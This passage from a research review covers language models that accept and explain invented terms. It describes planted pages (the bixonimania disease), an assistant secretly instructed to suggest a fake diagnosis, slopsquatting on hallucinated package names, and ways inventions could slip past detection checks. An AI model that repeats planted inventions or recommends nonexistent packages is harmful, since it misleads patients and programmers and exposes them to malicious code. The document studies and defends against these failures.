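Guerra and colleagues also looked at which ordinary web pages ChatGPT retrieves and cites. They used 282 questions from an existing test of web search and recorded 15 features of the pages that came up. Using correct technical terms was associated with 2.3 times the odds of retrieval and 1.7 times the odds of citation. Fluent prose was associated with lower odds of both (0.67 and 0.58 times). An authoritative tone and plain language were also associated with fewer citations.

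This is a correlation, and ChatGPT judged which pages were fluent. Pages full of figures and lists may score as less fluent while containing more of the facts needed to answer a question. The researchers then included statistics, technical terms, citations, a summary and safety advice in most of their planted pages, and left these features out of ten. The two groups did about equally well, and the results ruled out a difference as large as a doubling or halving of the odds. The site hosting a page mattered much more than the way the page was written.

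An attacker who plants a page therefore gains more from getting it retrieved than from making it sound natural. This is consistent with the view that a model with a search tool relies more on having a source than on how the term looks. Guerra and colleagues planted only one page per topic, so they did not test what happens when several pages repeat the same invention and appear to confirm one another.

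### The invented disease

The best-known planted invention is bixonimania, a skin condition that supposedly makes the eyelids pink and sore after too much blue light from screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made it up with her team. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she had been teaching students where language models get their data, and wanted an example they could follow from the first mention of a condition to a chatbot's advice.

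The team published two blog posts, the first in March 2024, and two preprints (papers that other researchers have not reviewed) in late April and early May. They left many clues that a person could notice. The ending "-mania" belongs to psychiatry and would be odd in the name of a skin condition. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", the university does not exist, and the papers thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. One paper includes the words "this entire paper is made up".

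Chatbots repeated the invention within weeks. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini said that too much exposure to blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these replies answered questions that named the disease, and others answered questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

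Osmanovic Thunström tells Scientific American that when she described red or pink eyelids, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested the invented disease, bixonimania, only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses. Those details may have led a search tool to the planted texts, which use similar wording.

The invention also entered the medical literature. In November 2024, the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes. It cited one of the preprints and mentioned bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the study on 30 March 2026. Its stated reason, in *Retraction* (2026), was that the study contained three irrelevant references, including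 one to "a fictitious disease". The study's authors disagreed with the decision.

Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she reports no comparison of chatbots' replies before and after the study came out. After *Nature* described the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began giving corrected answers.

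### False familiarity, or a false source?

The bixonimania experiment shows that chatbots can give advice about an invented disease described in planted texts, but it is much weaker evidence that those texts made the disease familiar to the underlying models.

The timing suggests that the earliest replies drew on web search. Only a few weeks passed between the first blog post and the replies from April 2024, and developers usually need much longer to collect new data, train a model on it and release it. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, so it could have read the posts directly. Osmanovic Thunström expected the texts to reach models through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she also mentions live search. The replies from 2025 could have drawn on either training data or search. Asking the same questions with search switched off would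 have helped to distinguish the two, but neither her account nor Smithsonian magazine's describes such a test.

Chatbots might have given some of these replies even if the team had planted nothing. The models that Jung and Gonen tested explained many invented terms that nobody had planted. Copilot called bixonimania intriguing and rare, but a model could say that of almost any unfamiliar disease. Gemini's answer is better evidence that the planted texts had an effect, because it gave the cause that the team had made up, blue light, which a model would be unlikely to guess from the name alone. It is also better evidence when a chatbot suggested bixonimania to someone who had mentioned only symptoms, because a model would be unlikely to come up with that name by itself.

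If a chatbot found one of the preprints and summarised it, it may have correctly judged that it did not know the term and looked it up for that reason. Its mistake was to trust what it found. Checking the source would address that mistake, whereas a model that skips the search because the wording sounds natural needs a different remedy.

At least one of the preprints stated outright that it was made up, so "correct use of a false source" is too generous a description of what the chatbots did. A chatbot that read the whole text had the evidence it needed to reject the disease. The chatbots may have seen only a short extract, or they may have read the admission and failed to act on it. We can't tell from the published replies which happened.

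If the planted texts did enter the training data, the model's sense of familiarity would be accurate in a narrow way, because the model would have encountered the word before and might even have stored "facts" about it. The error would be to treat that familiarity as evidence that the disease exists. This is closer to illusory truth in people, who have also seen the repeated statement before but draw the wrong conclusion from having seen it. A natural-sounding term that no one has planted is a different case, because any familiarity it produces comes from its form alone.

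| What happened | Has the model met the term before? | Where the error lies | Expected result with search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural wording misleads the model | No | The estimate of what it knows | It still explains the term |
| A search finds a planted page | Only in the prompt | Trust in the page | It abstains, unless it guesses |
| Planted text enters the training data | Yes | Trust in what it learned | It repeats the planted details |

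### Doctors who accept an invented diagnosis

An invention that a model has accepted can do harm only if people accept it too. Le Guellec and colleagues at Lille University Hospital in France tested whether physicians would accept one in *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis* (2026). 山下 (Yamashita, 2026) reports in *AIが生成した“存在しない病名”、研修医の44％が信用 見抜けた医師との差は？*, an article for the news site ITmedia, that the researchers asked 41 physicians to diagnose brain scans using an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to list "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that does not exist, as the most likely diagnosis.

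Eighteen of the physicians (44%) added the disease to their own list of possible diagnoses. Fifteen of the 18 kept the correct diagnosis first and put the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in it was 37%, compared with 80% for the diagnosis they ranked first.

Of the 26 physicians with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, the reading of brain scans, 18 accepted the disease, while none of the 15 with more training did. A physician who knows the field well can reason that they would have heard of such a disease if it existed. People seem to use similar reasoning to reject real words that they do not remember seeing on a list. But the study did not assign training at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as their willingness to overrule a computer.

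Despite the planted error, the physicians' diagnostic accuracy rose from 52% before they consulted the assistant to 61% afterwards. Those who accepted the invented disease improved about as much as those who rejected it, so a measure based only on the top diagnosis would not have detected the problem. An invented disease in second place could still lead a doctor to order an unnecessary test or mention the disease in a patient's records.

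The researchers put the disease into the assistant's instructions, so the study shows what physicians do when an assistant suggests an invented disease, but not how often an assistant would suggest one unprompted. It also does not show whether the physicians found neurocadmiumatosis convincing because the name sounds medical. "Neuro-" and "cadmium" hint at metal poisoning of the nervous system, so a physician could guess what the disease might be. To test the effect of the name, researchers would have to compare it with a clumsier one and with a real diagnosis that does not fit the scan.

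Ordinary errors from an AI assistant can also mislead doctors trained in AI. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult GPT-4o on six fictitious cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions with serious errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model, and the group assigned to the flawed suggestions did significantly worse. The random assignment makes it clearer that the bad advice caused the worse performance, although the errors did not involve invented diseases.

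### Attackers who make the invention real

When a model invents the name of a software package, an attacker can create a real package with that name. On many public package registries, anyone can register an unused name, so the attacker can upload malicious code under the invented one. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

The attack works best if models invent the same names repeatedly, since the attacker has to register a name before the next programmer asks for it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured this by having 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers reran prompts that had led to an invented package, 43% of those packages came up in all ten reruns.

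Those models are now old, and current ones may invent fewer packages on their own. But Dasu and colleagues found that recent models still readily accept an invented package if the user names it first. To exploit this, an attacker would first have to spread the name, for example in a forum post or a planted tutorial. In the tests by Spracklen and colleagues, the model came up with the name itself, so an attacker only had to watch for names that recur.

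A 2024 demonstration by security researcher Bar Lanyado shows that people do install such packages. He found that models often recommended a package called "huggingface-cli", although no package had that name. He registered an empty one under the name, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in about three months. Automated systems can account for some downloads, so the number of people who followed a model's advice was probably smaller.

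This attack can work without familiarity or fluency. The model may produce the name simply because it resembles the names of real packages, and the attacker does not need to influence the model. Once the attacker has registered the name, a model or programmer who checks it in the most obvious way, by looking it up, will find that the package exists.

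## What would make the decision to answer harder to fool?

The decision to answer would be harder to fool if it rested on evidence that fluent wording alone can't supply. An attacker can easily make an invented name sound natural, but it is harder to make a model recall facts about that name or to fill the web with independent pages about it. Researchers have tested several checks of this kind individually, but none of the studies here combines them and tests the combination on inventions that differ only in how natural they sound.

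### Four signals a gate can use

A gate can estimate what the model knows in at least four ways.

- First-token entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its reply. It is low when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it.
- Stated confidence is the answer the model gives when someone asks how sure it is.
- A familiarity probe reads the model's activations at the end of the question.
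- Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning.

To calculate semantic entropy, software samples several answers, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and applies this formula:

H = −Σ p · ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. If all five answers agree, the entropy is 0. If three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, it is 0.95. If all five differ, it is 1.61.

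In the larger study of Polish names, Brzezinka compared three of these signals in the largest model of each family. The first three rows of the table show how well each signal separated 240 real names from 80 invented ones. The last three rows use only the real names and show how well each signal separated names the model usually got wrong from names it usually got right.

| AUROC | Bielik 11B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | PLLuM 12B |
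|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or invented: familiarity probe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Real or invented: first-token entropy | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Real or invented: semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Wrong or right: familiarity probe | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Wrong or right: first-token entropy | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Wrong or right: semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

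The probe was clearly the best at detecting invented names. Semantic entropy did no better than chance in two of the models, probably because many of the real names were obscure. Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM gave mostly wrong answers for 84–98% of the entities, and a model guessing about a real person may vary its answers as much as one guessing about an invented person.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers more consistently than the probe. The probe scored higher in Qwen3, but that model usually got only 7 of the 240 real names right, so the figures for it are rough. The probe's score of 0.41 in Gemma 4 is misleading, because the automated judge counted most refusals as correct and Gemma 4 refused mainly on unfamiliar names.

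Semantic entropy also takes more computation than the probe, because it needs five complete answers and another model to group them. The probe needs only one pass through the question, so software can use it to send a question to a search tool before the model starts answering. Probes can also work when the language and names in the questions change. Brzezinka trained probes on questions in Polish or English, then tested them on questions in the other language with new names. The probes kept 98–100% of their AUROC in the Bielik models, but only 74–93% in Gemma 4.

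Brzezinka did not test stated confidence, but Xia, Zhang and colleagues did in *Knowing Without Naming* (2026). They gave six models the definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words and asked for each word. Before each attempt, the model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. These ratings barely predicted whether it would then name the word. Even when the researchers asked in a way meant to spread the ratings out, the AUROC was only 0.50–0.59.

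Signals calculated from the model did better, at 0.52–0.84. They included variation among 20 sampled answers and the probability of the token "Yes" when the confidence question allowed only yes or no. A gate should therefore measure a model's probabilities rather than rely on its self-reports. But these signals may partly reflect how hard a word is for any model. The other five models' failure rate on a word predicted a model's failure better than a probe of its own activations did.

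### Which inventions would get past each signal?

None of these experiments tried to defeat the signals with fluent inventions, so the weaknesses below are inferences from how each signal works.

First-token entropy would fail when a term's explanation has an obvious opening. A reply to "What is levamisole dermatitis?" will probably begin by repeating the term, which makes the first token nearly certain whether or not the model knows anything about the condition.

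Relying on a model's stated confidence would fail for a term made of familiar words from a field the model knows well, such as "annualized credit". Models can also falsely claim to recognize ordinary-looking names, as they did in Wang and Song's test.

An attacker could fool a familiarity probe with a name that has typical letters and common parts, because spelling alone separated Brzezinka's real names from the invented ones fairly well. Planting the name in training data might work too. A probe trained on the names of people and cities may be unreliable for phrases such as "fixed-rate deduction", where every word is familiar.

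Semantic entropy would fail on a term whose parts suggest only one definition. If a model explains "levamisole dermatitis" five times, it will probably describe a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole each time. Wrong answers can be very stable even without an attacker. Xia and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B for the word that means countries managing their foreign relations without consulting others. It answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts, although it reliably picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from a list of four. Semantic entropy would also miss an invented software package that a model recommends every time.

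These weaknesses overlap, so an invented phrase made of familiar technical words could get past all four signals. PhantomBench suggests that models explain such phrases more often than they explain invented single words.

### Checks that demand recall

People can easily feel that they have seen a plausible name before, but they will find it harder to produce the name from a description. *Zero-Resource Hallucination Prevention for Large Language Models* (Luo, Xiao and Ma, 2023) introduces a check based on this difference, called SELF-FAMILIARITY, which needs no outside information and runs before the model answers the user.

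1. Software picks out the specialist terms in the question. It rejoins terms that it has split by mistake, such as "2023 United States debt-ceiling crisis", and drops the 10,000 most common words.
2. The model explains each term in a short paragraph.
3. Software replaces the words of the term with dots wherever they appear in the explanation, so that the model cannot copy them.
4. The model reads the masked explanation and answers the question of what it is related to. Software makes it look for replies that contain the original term, and records the probability of the likeliest one as the familiarity score.
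5. If the question contains several terms, software averages their scores and gives more weight to terms with rarer words. If the result is below a threshold, the model doesn't answer.

Luo and colleagues set the threshold by running the check on 451 questions about 192 well-known subjects.

Suppose a model explains aspirin as a common painkiller that also thins the blood. If the name is then hidden and the model has to guess it from the explanation, "aspirin" is a likely answer. Now suppose the model explains the invented drug "Clutterine" as a medicine for compulsive hoarding. Given only that explanation, it might guess a real antidepressant, but it is very unlikely to guess "Clutterine", even if the explanation sounds as convincing as the one for aspirin.

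Luo and colleagues tested the check on 515 questions about 106 real and 74 fictional terms. They counted every fictional term as unfamiliar and had GPT-4 judge which real terms each model could explain. The check's AUROC was 0.92–0.93 in all four models. Asking a model directly whether it recognised the terms gave an AUROC of 0.81 in Vicuna 13B but only 0.51–0.64 in the other three. When people instead of GPT-4 judged familiarity, the check scored 0.89 in Vicuna.

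Many of the fictional terms probably sounded natural because they were based on real ones, but Luo and colleagues did not compare natural-sounding terms with clumsy ones. They tested models from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters. The check also requires control over how the model generates text, so someone who can only chat with a commercial model cannot run it in this form. That person could still ask the model for the hidden term several times and see whether the term appears in its answers.

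#### What pseudowords add

Xia and colleagues provide indirect support for this approach. When a model had failed to name a word in 21 attempts, they gave it the definition again with a first letter. For four of the models, they compared three kinds of hint on the same English definitions.

| First letter given with the definition | How often the model produced the intended word |
|---|---|
| The correct word's | 53–73% |
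| That of a real word that did not answer the definition | 14–21% |
| A pseudoword's | 0 of 1,600 cases |

In Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the models produced the pseudoword in 1 of 1,596 cases. A small hint can therefore lead a model to produce a word it has learned, even one that does not fit the definition, but almost never a word that does not exist.

The idea that this would make a good defence is an inference. The definitions described real words, whereas in SELF-FAMILIARITY the model works from its own explanation of the invented term. The prompt also asked for a real word, so a model searching through real words would never reach a pseudoword. Xia and colleagues point out that their result cannot show whether the model has not stored a string or rules it out because it isn't a word. This matters less for a gate, because the model fails to return the invented term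 either way.

#### Where recall fails

Recall should work best on invented single words and worst on phrases whose meaning follows from their parts. SELF-FAMILIARITY would hide "levamisole" and "dermatitis" in the model's explanation, but "inflammation of the skin caused by a deworming drug" might remain. The model could rebuild "levamisole dermatitis" from that description without ever having seen the phrase. Luo and colleagues do not report results for such phrases separately.

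The recall check can also reject real words. The models in Xia and colleagues' study failed to name 15–29% of the English words in 21 attempts, although they could usually recognise them afterwards. The researchers had chosen difficult words, so these rates are probably higher than for ordinary vocabulary. When given the correct first letter, the models recovered 62% of the words they had missed, compared with 11% when they tried again without it. The check could therefore supply the first letter, which would help with many real words but probably not with pseudowords. For facts that were not about words, the same hint recovered only 2% of failures.

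Obscure real things are a bigger problem. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 research papers and asked who wrote them. Their main error rate, which counts both invented and missing authors, was over 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. When the researchers offered a choice of answers instead, the results suggested that the models had mostly failed to retrieve authors they had some knowledge of. A gate that required recall would treat many of these papers as unknown, and the model would abstain too often if it then simply declined to answer. Looking the paper up would be safer.

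### Asking first whether the term exists

A simpler check is to ask the model whether a term exists before asking what it means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a distinction that helps explain when this should work. It separates confabulations, in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge, from semantic illusions, in which the model answers a question wrongly but can answer it correctly when it is worded differently. A model that denies a term exists in one conversation and defines it in another is making a mistake close to a semantic illusion, and asking first whether the term exists could prevent it.

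Jung and Gonen's results show how much there is to gain. The models in the table answered questions about roughly 1,000 invented terms.

| Share of invented terms | Accepted as existing | Explained when asked for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, distilled version | 9% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

If an assistant explained only terms that the model had first judged to be real, it would explain at most the share of invented terms in the middle column. Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate would fall from 40% to at most 7%, but Gemma 3 12B would still explain up to a third of the invented terms. Jung and Gonen asked the two questions separately, so these limits assume that the model would judge terms the same way if its judgment determined which ones the assistant explained. The table also leaves out real terms, so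 it doesn't show how many of them this check would reject.

Asking a model whether a term exists probably works best in a new conversation that contains nothing but the term. Models sometimes elaborate on a flawed premise to stay consistent with what came before, so a model that has already explained a term may go on to defend it. A new conversation also removes any expert wording and requests for a document. However, some real terms are hard to recognise without context. An abbreviation may mean one thing in medicine and another in finance, so the question may have to include the name of the field.

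### Looking it up

Unlike asking a model whether something exists, a search doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it is especially useful for telling an invention from something real but new. Luo and colleagues asked Vicuna 13B about Beyfortus, then a newly approved drug, and the model gave false information. SELF-FAMILIARITY flagged the name as unfamiliar. After a search engine supplied background on the drug, the model answered correctly.

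A search should find nothing for most invented terms, which gives the model a reason to abstain. Jung and Gonen describe three situations where search is less useful. A search for an obscure real term may return a few pages, but the model may still invent details about it. Searches in languages other than English may miss real terms. And some organisations, for example in health care and national security, may not want a model to send questions to a search engine.

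Search can also make a model less likely to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, had false premises or left out necessary information. On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that models got right from 56% to 69%, but lowered their abstention rate on unanswerable ones from 55% to 48%. One small model, Hermes 3 3B, accounts for more than half of that fall. Its abstention rate dropped from 61% to 28%, while the other models' rates changed much less.

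Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend more on what its search finds than on whether it searches. Xie and colleagues sorted the pages found for unanswerable questions into those that appeared to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained 89–99% of the time when all the pages indicated there was no answer, but only 16–20% of the time when all of them appeared to support one. The pages may not explain the whole difference, because questions with only negative evidence may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable.

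Pages of the negative kind made up only 13–22% of the results. People rarely publish a page to record that something does not exist, so a search for "levamisole dermatitis" is more likely to return pages about levamisole and about dermatitis than one explaining that nobody uses the phrase. Some search tools rank pages by how close they are in meaning and return the nearest ones even if none contains the term. An assistant could counter this by also searching for the exact phrase and giving the model the number of matches, including when it is zero.

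Xie and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding ten artificial documents with negative evidence for every question. Abstention rose only from 50% to 54%, possibly because the search tool ranked those documents low. Changes to the instructions helped more. The researchers told models they could abstain, showed them examples, or had them first judge whether the question had an answer. Each change raised abstention to 60–63% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by one or two percentage points.

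Planted pages can also defeat look-up, because a search for an invented term then finds a match, as with the made-up disease bixonimania. Counting matches is therefore not enough, and an assistant could also check whether the pages come from unconnected sources, how old they are, and whether a reference work that should mention the term does. A new disease described only by one group of authors would fail these checks, but so would some real discoveries in their first months. In such cases, the assistant can report who makes the claim without confirming it.

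### Training a model to abstain

The checks so far work around the model. Developers can also train the model itself to act on the signals it already carries.

In R-Tuning, a common method, developers first ask the model a large set of questions. They keep the correct answer as the training target for each question the model gets right, and use "I don't know" for the rest. Some of these targets are misleading, because a model can guess right without knowing the answer, or know the answer and get it wrong once.

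An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, try to remove the misleading examples with a method called GeoDe. They first train a probe on 10,000 trivia questions to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly. The probe defines a boundary between the two groups, and each new question lies at some distance from it:

d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖

Here x is the list of activations for the question, and w and b are numbers the probe has learned. A positive d predicts a correct answer and a negative d a wrong one. With w = (3, 4) and b = −5, questions with activations (5, 5), (1, 1) and (−3, −4) get distances of 6, 0.4 and −6. GeoDe would keep the questions at 6 and −6 and drop the one at 0.4, because it is so close to the boundary that the probe's prediction is unreliable. The researchers kept the quarter of the questions farthest from the boundary and trained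 the model only on those.

GeoDe scored 77.1 out of 100 on trivia questions with Llama 3 8B and 77.6 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 74.4 and 75.0 for R-Tuning. The score combines answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones. Training Qwen3 on the questions nearest the boundary gave a lower score (73.2), which supports the idea that those examples are noisy.

An and colleagues also tested the models on things that do not exist, using questions from *ALCUNA* (2023), a benchmark of artificial entities made by mixing the properties of real ones from the same class. The benchmark is named after one such entity, which combines features of the alpaca and the vicuña.

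| Share of questions about artificial entities on which the model abstained | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Told to abstain when unsure, no training | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| R-Tuning | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| GeoDe | 98.2% | 94.5% |

GeoDe worked much better than R-Tuning in Qwen3 but made no difference in Llama 3. All these questions were unanswerable, so some of the gain may come from general caution. The trained models abstained less often on questions that contradict common sense about real things. An and colleagues suggest that familiar subjects create an illusion of knowledge. If so, an invention built from familiar words may be harder for these models than an obviously artificial one.

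GeoDe also depends on a probe of the model's activations to pick its training examples, so it may not teach the model to reject a natural-sounding invention that looks familiar in those activations. The training questions were about real subjects, so they didn't train the model to handle invented terms.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use rewards instead. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on worked examples, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and receives points. A correct answer earns 1 point. If the question has an answer, the model loses 1 point for replying "I don't know". If it has none, that reply earns 0.3 points, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explains what is missing or wrong. For an invented term, the right explanation would be that the term does not seem to exist.

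| Model | Unanswerable questions refused | Refused with a correct explanation | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% |
| Given five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% |

In signal-detection terms, an attempt at an answerable question is a hit and an attempt at an unanswerable one is a false alarm. Training raised d′ from about −0.4 to 1.3, so the model became better at telling the questions apart as well as more cautious. Removing the penalty left d′ almost unchanged but moved the criterion from −0.2 to 0.3, so most of the extra refusals came from a higher threshold for answering. Putting examples in the prompt gave most of the improvement without any training. The gain also depends on the benchmark.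 On SelfAware, the untrained model already refused 82% of the unanswerable questions, and training raised this to 91%.

Abstain-R1's test includes questions from *ALCUNA*, which probably make up its biology part. In that part, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 20% to 82%, while needless refusals fell from 34% to 25%. But Liang and colleagues also took training examples from *ALCUNA*, so the model may have learned to recognise that style of question.

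Both methods have therefore been tested on invented things, some of which may have had natural-sounding names. Neither paper compares natural names with clumsy ones or reports whether the names that still got an answer were more fluent than the others.

### One invented term, check by check

Suppose a user asks an assistant how drug companies use entermolecule chemistry. The wording implies that the term is real and encourages a long answer. The assistant could respond with the following steps, although nobody has tested this particular sequence.

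1. *Isolate the term.* Software extracts "entermolecule chemistry" and sets the rest of the question aside. This removes the presupposition and the request for an explanation from the checks that follow.
2. *Read the familiarity signal.* If the operator can see the model's activations, a probe scores the term before the model writes anything. A low score sends the question straight to the search tool. A high score settles little, because "chemistry" is familiar and "entermolecule" has ordinary parts.
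3. *Ask whether it exists.* A new conversation contains only this question. It catches cases in which the model would reject the term if asked directly but would explain it if asked for a meaning.
4. *Demand recall.* The model explains the term, software hides it, and the model tries to recover it. A vague account of large molecules in the gut could lead to many names, and "entermolecule" would be an unlikely one. This adds a test that a plausible spelling alone should not pass.
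5. *Search for the exact phrase.* This adds evidence from outside the model. Most newly invented terms would have no matches. This one may now lead to Jung and Gonen's paper, which presents it as an invention, and a page like that is the clearest negative evidence a search can return.
6. *Reply with what is missing.* The assistant tells the user that it can't find the term, mentions the closest real subject and asks where the user saw it. If the search had found a real but obscure term, the assistant would answer from the pages and name them.

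Each check adds less than its own success rate suggests, because the same invention can get past several of them. Suppose a model explains 400 of 1,000 inventions when asked what they mean, but accepts only 70 when asked whether they exist. If the recall check caught 80% of any group of inventions, 14 of them would be left. But the 70 may be mostly phrases such as "levamisole dermatitis", which are also the ones a model can rebuild from a description. If the recall check caught only 30% of those, 49 would remain. The search result depends on what people have published, not on how natural a name sounds to the model, so the search is likely to remove many of the inventions that the other checks miss, unless someone has planted a page.

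## How should a defence be tested, and what does it cost?

A test of a defence should measure how often an attacker succeeds after many tries, not just one. To show whether fluency is the cause, it should vary how natural the inventions sound while keeping everything else the same. It should also count how many real things the model declines to explain once the defence is added.

### Why an average rate understates an attack

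Most benchmarks report the share of inventions that fool a model on a single try, but an attacker needs only one invention that works. When Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 3.6 Flash whether invented terms existed, it accepted 6.3% of them. Suppose an attacker tries 20 such terms at random. Each fails with probability 0.937, so all 20 fail with probability 0.937^20, or about 27%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

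1 − (1 − 0.063)^20 ≈ 0.73

An attacker would have a 48% chance of getting at least one invention accepted in ten tries, and a 96% chance in fifty. To keep that chance at 5% over 20 tries, the model could accept only about one invention in 390.

The formula assumes that the attacker picks inventions at random and that the results are independent. Twenty variants of the same invention would break the second assumption, because they would tend to pass or fail together.

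The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they try new inventions or repeat the same one. If every invention passes 6.3% of the time, repeating one 20 times gives a 73% chance of at least one success. If 6.3% of inventions always pass and the rest never do, repeating a random one leaves the chance at 6.3%. Trying 20 different inventions gives a 73% chance in both cases. A benchmark that tests each invention only once cannot distinguish these cases.

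Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by estimating how the chance of success varies from item to item. They studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. From 100 tries per item, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth.

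An attacker who chooses which inventions to try succeeds more often than the formula predicts. In PhantomBench, Qwen 2.5 7B accepted 2.7% of the single-word medical inventions as real, but 9.2% of those based on disease names. At those rates, the chance that at least one of twenty random tries succeeds is 42% with the first kind and 86% with the second. An attacker could learn which kind works better from the published results, without using the model. They could also screen inventions on an open model, or adjust each new one according to the replies to earlier ones.

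More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of abstentions as explanations, a model that always abstains will still appear to fail at least once in 20 tries about a third of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They also show that, for one type of jailbreak, a search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while a language model that assessed the content of the replies counted 2.7%. In many cases the tested model had merely translated the request. A tester should therefore ask about each successful invention again in a new conversation and have a person read the replies. Asking again also shows whether the invention would fool the model when someone else asks about it.

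Results are comparable only if each defence faces the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likens setting the best of many tries against a single try to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. In one comparison, Nguyen and colleagues changed the number of tries and how an attack method used them, and the method went from 32 percentage points ahead of another to 50 points behind. If a full test would take too many queries, testers can try to forecast the result. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to estimate the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000.

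### A test that isolates fluency

An experiment on fluency would have to vary three properties separately.

| Property | Versions | How to measure or control it |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Clumsy, intermediate, smooth | Average log-probability in the tested model, plus ratings by people |
| Likeness to a real term | Close, distant | Number of letters or words that differ from the nearest real term |
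| Wording of the question | Open, presupposing | The same request with and without "if this is a real term" |

This gives 12 combinations. The inventions in each should have the same average length and the same average number of tokens. Because models split words into tokens differently, the tester has to match the token counts again for each model.

*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (Ku and Pierrehumbert, 2026) shows how to control naturalness in single words. The researchers scored each word by how probable each of its sounds is in English given the two before it, then paired real words with invented ones that had the same number of sounds and nearly the same score, such as "pencil" with "blaver". An older test, built with the pseudoword program Wuggy, did not match words this way. The real word had the more typical sounds in 70.3% of that test's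 pairs, so a model that had learned only sound patterns could score about 70%.

They also made inverted pairs, in which the invented word sounds more natural than the real one, such as "noment" paired with "kinetic". Eight small research models gave the real word a higher probability in 77–99% of the matched pairs but only 40–51% of the inverted ones, so their probabilities depended heavily on how typical a word sounded. The models did not answer questions, so this does not show that a chat model would explain "noment". But inverted pairs would test a gate well. A model whose gate relied on fluency would tend to explain "noment" and abstain on "kinetic", while one whose gate relied on stored knowledge would do the opposite.

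"Noment" is also one letter away from "moment", which shows why a test needs a separate control for resemblance to real words. Very natural invented words often resemble real ones, so a tester may have to generate many candidates to find natural ones that don't.

Some invented candidates will turn out to be real. Jung and Gonen checked for this by searching a large text collection and, for a sample, the web. A candidate can also sound like a real word. Ku and Pierrehumbert rejected 3,244 for this reason while building the inverted pairs, more than the 2,000 pairs they kept. The tester should repeat the web search just before the experiment and keep the list private, since a published invention can enter search results and training data.

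#### Real terms for comparison

The test also needs obscure real terms, including some coined after the model's training data ended. In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and dated their first appearance. Without any context, 13 commercial models correctly defined an average of 34.7% of the words from before their training cutoff and 11.1% of those from after it. People use these later words naturally, but the model has had little or no chance to learn them, so if it treats them as familiar, the word's form is a likely reason.

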